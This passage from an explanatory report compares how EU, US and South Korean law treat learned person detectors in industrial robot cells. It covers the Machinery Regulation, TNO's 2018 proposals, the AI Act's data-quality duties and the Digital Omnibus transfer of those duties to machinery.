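The outcome in the second row depends on the answer, because the second list has no entry for a person detector that is never sold separately, and ordinary robot cells are on neither list. On the narrow reading, a company could build a frozen detector into its own cell, give it sole control over whether the arm stops, and declare the cell safe without any outside check. The three duties on movement space, recording and correction would not apply either, because they depend on similar wording. The text permits this, though it seems a poor result for a law meant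 to cover the risks of new technology.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first four chapters came out in October 2026, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI in safety functions. The guide will not be binding, so a court could still decide differently. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer who builds in a frozen detector would be wise to involve a notified body, because the law may require one.

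Type-examination certificates issued under the 2006 Directive stay valid until they expire, but according to the European Commission, products covered by the new AI requirements also need a supplementary certificate for those requirements.

### The Dutch proposals of 2018

Some of the Regulation's duties closely resemble proposals that the Dutch institute TNO made five years earlier, in the study that also contains the hypothetical welding robot. Steijn and colleagues wanted to know which requirements for machines that learn were missing from the old Directive. They invited 32 people and interviewed the twelve who agreed, including specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics. They then drafted nine requirements from the interviews and a workshop with industry.

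Six of TNO's own experts then discussed the drafts and scored each from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important), so the highest possible total was 18. An emergency stop came first with 16 points, followed by a log of the machine's decisions with 15. A requirement that machines show which parts of their analysis come from supervised learning got only 3.

The researchers did not choose the final seven requirements by score alone. They dropped the emergency stop because the Directive already required one. They replaced the lowest-scoring draft with a requirement that people can correct wrong decisions. They also dropped a duty to register tests publicly in advance, which the experts considered hard on small companies. They kept the requirement for transparent data, although it scored only 10 and some experts thought it extreme. The scores came from six experts at one institute, so they are best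 read as a record of a discussion.

| TNO's final requirement | Counterpart in the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Respond to people adequately and appropriately | Nearly the same words, under ergonomics |
| Indicate coming actions and the information behind them | Communicate planned actions, such as what the machine will do and why |
| Make no decisions about injury to people or damage | None |
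| Take no actions beyond the defined task and movement space | Nearly the same words |
| Allow correction after wrong decisions | Correction possible at all times |
| Make actions traceable through transparent data, test environments and decision criteria | Only in part, through the technical file |
| Log and keep the decision-making process | Record safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year |

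The third requirement would have been awkward to apply. Steijn and colleagues had ethical dilemmas in mind, but a detector that decides whether to stop for a worker is making a decision about injury in the ordinary sense.

The similarity extends to examples and wording. The Regulation gives gestures, facial expressions and body movement as ways to respond to people, and these examples appear in TNO's draft but not in its final version. The term "movement space" appears in TNO's final summary, where the draft had "working environment". A common source is therefore likely, but this does not prove that the study influenced the law. The Regulation's preamble cites a 2020 Commission report as the reason for covering new digital technologies. Techniques de l'Ingénieur traces the AI content to fewer than six member states, which would be consistent with a Dutch contribution but does not establish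 one.

TNO and the Regulation differ most on data. TNO wanted people to be able to trace a robot's actions back to the data sets behind it. The Regulation requires at most a description of the data. It sets no minimum standard for the data's quality, which a different law was supposed to do.

### The Digital Omnibus and the duty on data quality

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health and safety, and take into account the setting in which the system will work. These requirements address the problem of a detector trained on upright people and installed in a maintenance cell, where workers may crouch or lie down.

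Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act that has to apply by 2 August 2028. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law, and Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among others.

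*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes the change for machinery as a late and long-disputed amendment. The change was not in the European Commission's first proposal.

Industry argues that two laws would have regulated the same machine. The maker of the example cell would have had to assess the detector's risks under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, and produce two sets of documents. A UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) covers the effect on Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies. When they met officials in Belfast, businesses complained mainly about the complexity of complying with both regimes.

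Trade unions fear a gap in protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the view of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid double work, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Act's safeguards will survive the move.

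The Omnibus partly supports the unions on double work. Its preamble describes the AI Act as adding to product laws without duplicating them, and notes that companies may combine the two assessments. But it later gives possible overlaps as the reason to move machinery. The two points can both be true, since rules that do not contradict each other can still require two sets of forms.

The gap in time is smaller than the unions suggest. The high-risk duties for AI in products had not started when the Omnibus passed. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for all such products, including those that remain directly under the AI Act. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its requirements no later than toys or lifts do.

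If the Commission is late, the duties for the other products still start automatically on that date, but those for machinery don't start until the delegated act applies. The delegated act also only has to "reflect" the AI Act's requirements, so it could be weaker. For example, it could replace a duty to use representative data with a duty to describe the data, which the Machinery Regulation largely has already.

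Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that a system built to them conforms. Ståhl and Romani correctly object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. The late arrival of those standards is also a practical problem, and was one of the reasons for postponing the duties.

The Machinery Regulation's existing rules offer some protection in the meantime. A manufacturer has to assess the risk that the arm hits a worker and reduce it as far as possible, whatever the cause. A careful notified body will therefore ask how many crouching people the training data contain. But it has to derive that question from a general duty, and a manufacturer who assesses the detector without a notified body may never be asked. Ståhl and Romani overstate the gap when they write that the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific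 obligations, since the recording duty would produce at least part of the record missing in their example. However, only authorities can request that record under the Regulation, so the driver and the safety representative would still have no right to see it.

The future requirements will also depend on the dispute about frozen detectors. The Department for the Economy's document explains that a system in a machine is high-risk only if it serves safety or could endanger people by failing, and the product is on one of the Regulation's two lists. A listed product meets the second condition even if its manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following standards. A separately sold person detector meets both conditions. A frozen detector that a cell's maker builds into the cell meets the second only on the wide reading. On the narrow reading, neither the data quality rules nor the outside assessment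 would apply to it.

The UK government expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk at present. This is plausible, because a learned program that only improves speed or efficiency is not a safety function, and most plants still rely on conventional sensors to stop their machines.

### The United States and South Korea

American law puts most of the responsibility on the employer. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is voluntary, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. No federal rule requires a notified body or similar organisation to assess a learned detector, frozen or not. An American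 plant could put the example cell into service on its own judgement, but it would have to defend that judgement after an accident, so it has good reason to write a safety argument even if nobody asks for one.

South Korea, where the robot in Goseong killed a technician in 2023, has workplace safety rules that have long required a fence at least 1.8 metres high around robots that could injure workers. Where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence, the rules require safety mats or light curtains. An employer can omit the fence if the labour ministry accepts that the robot meets Korean or international safety standards. An unfenced cell that relies on a learned detector would have to qualify through this exception, but the international standard for robots does not explain how to judge such a detector.
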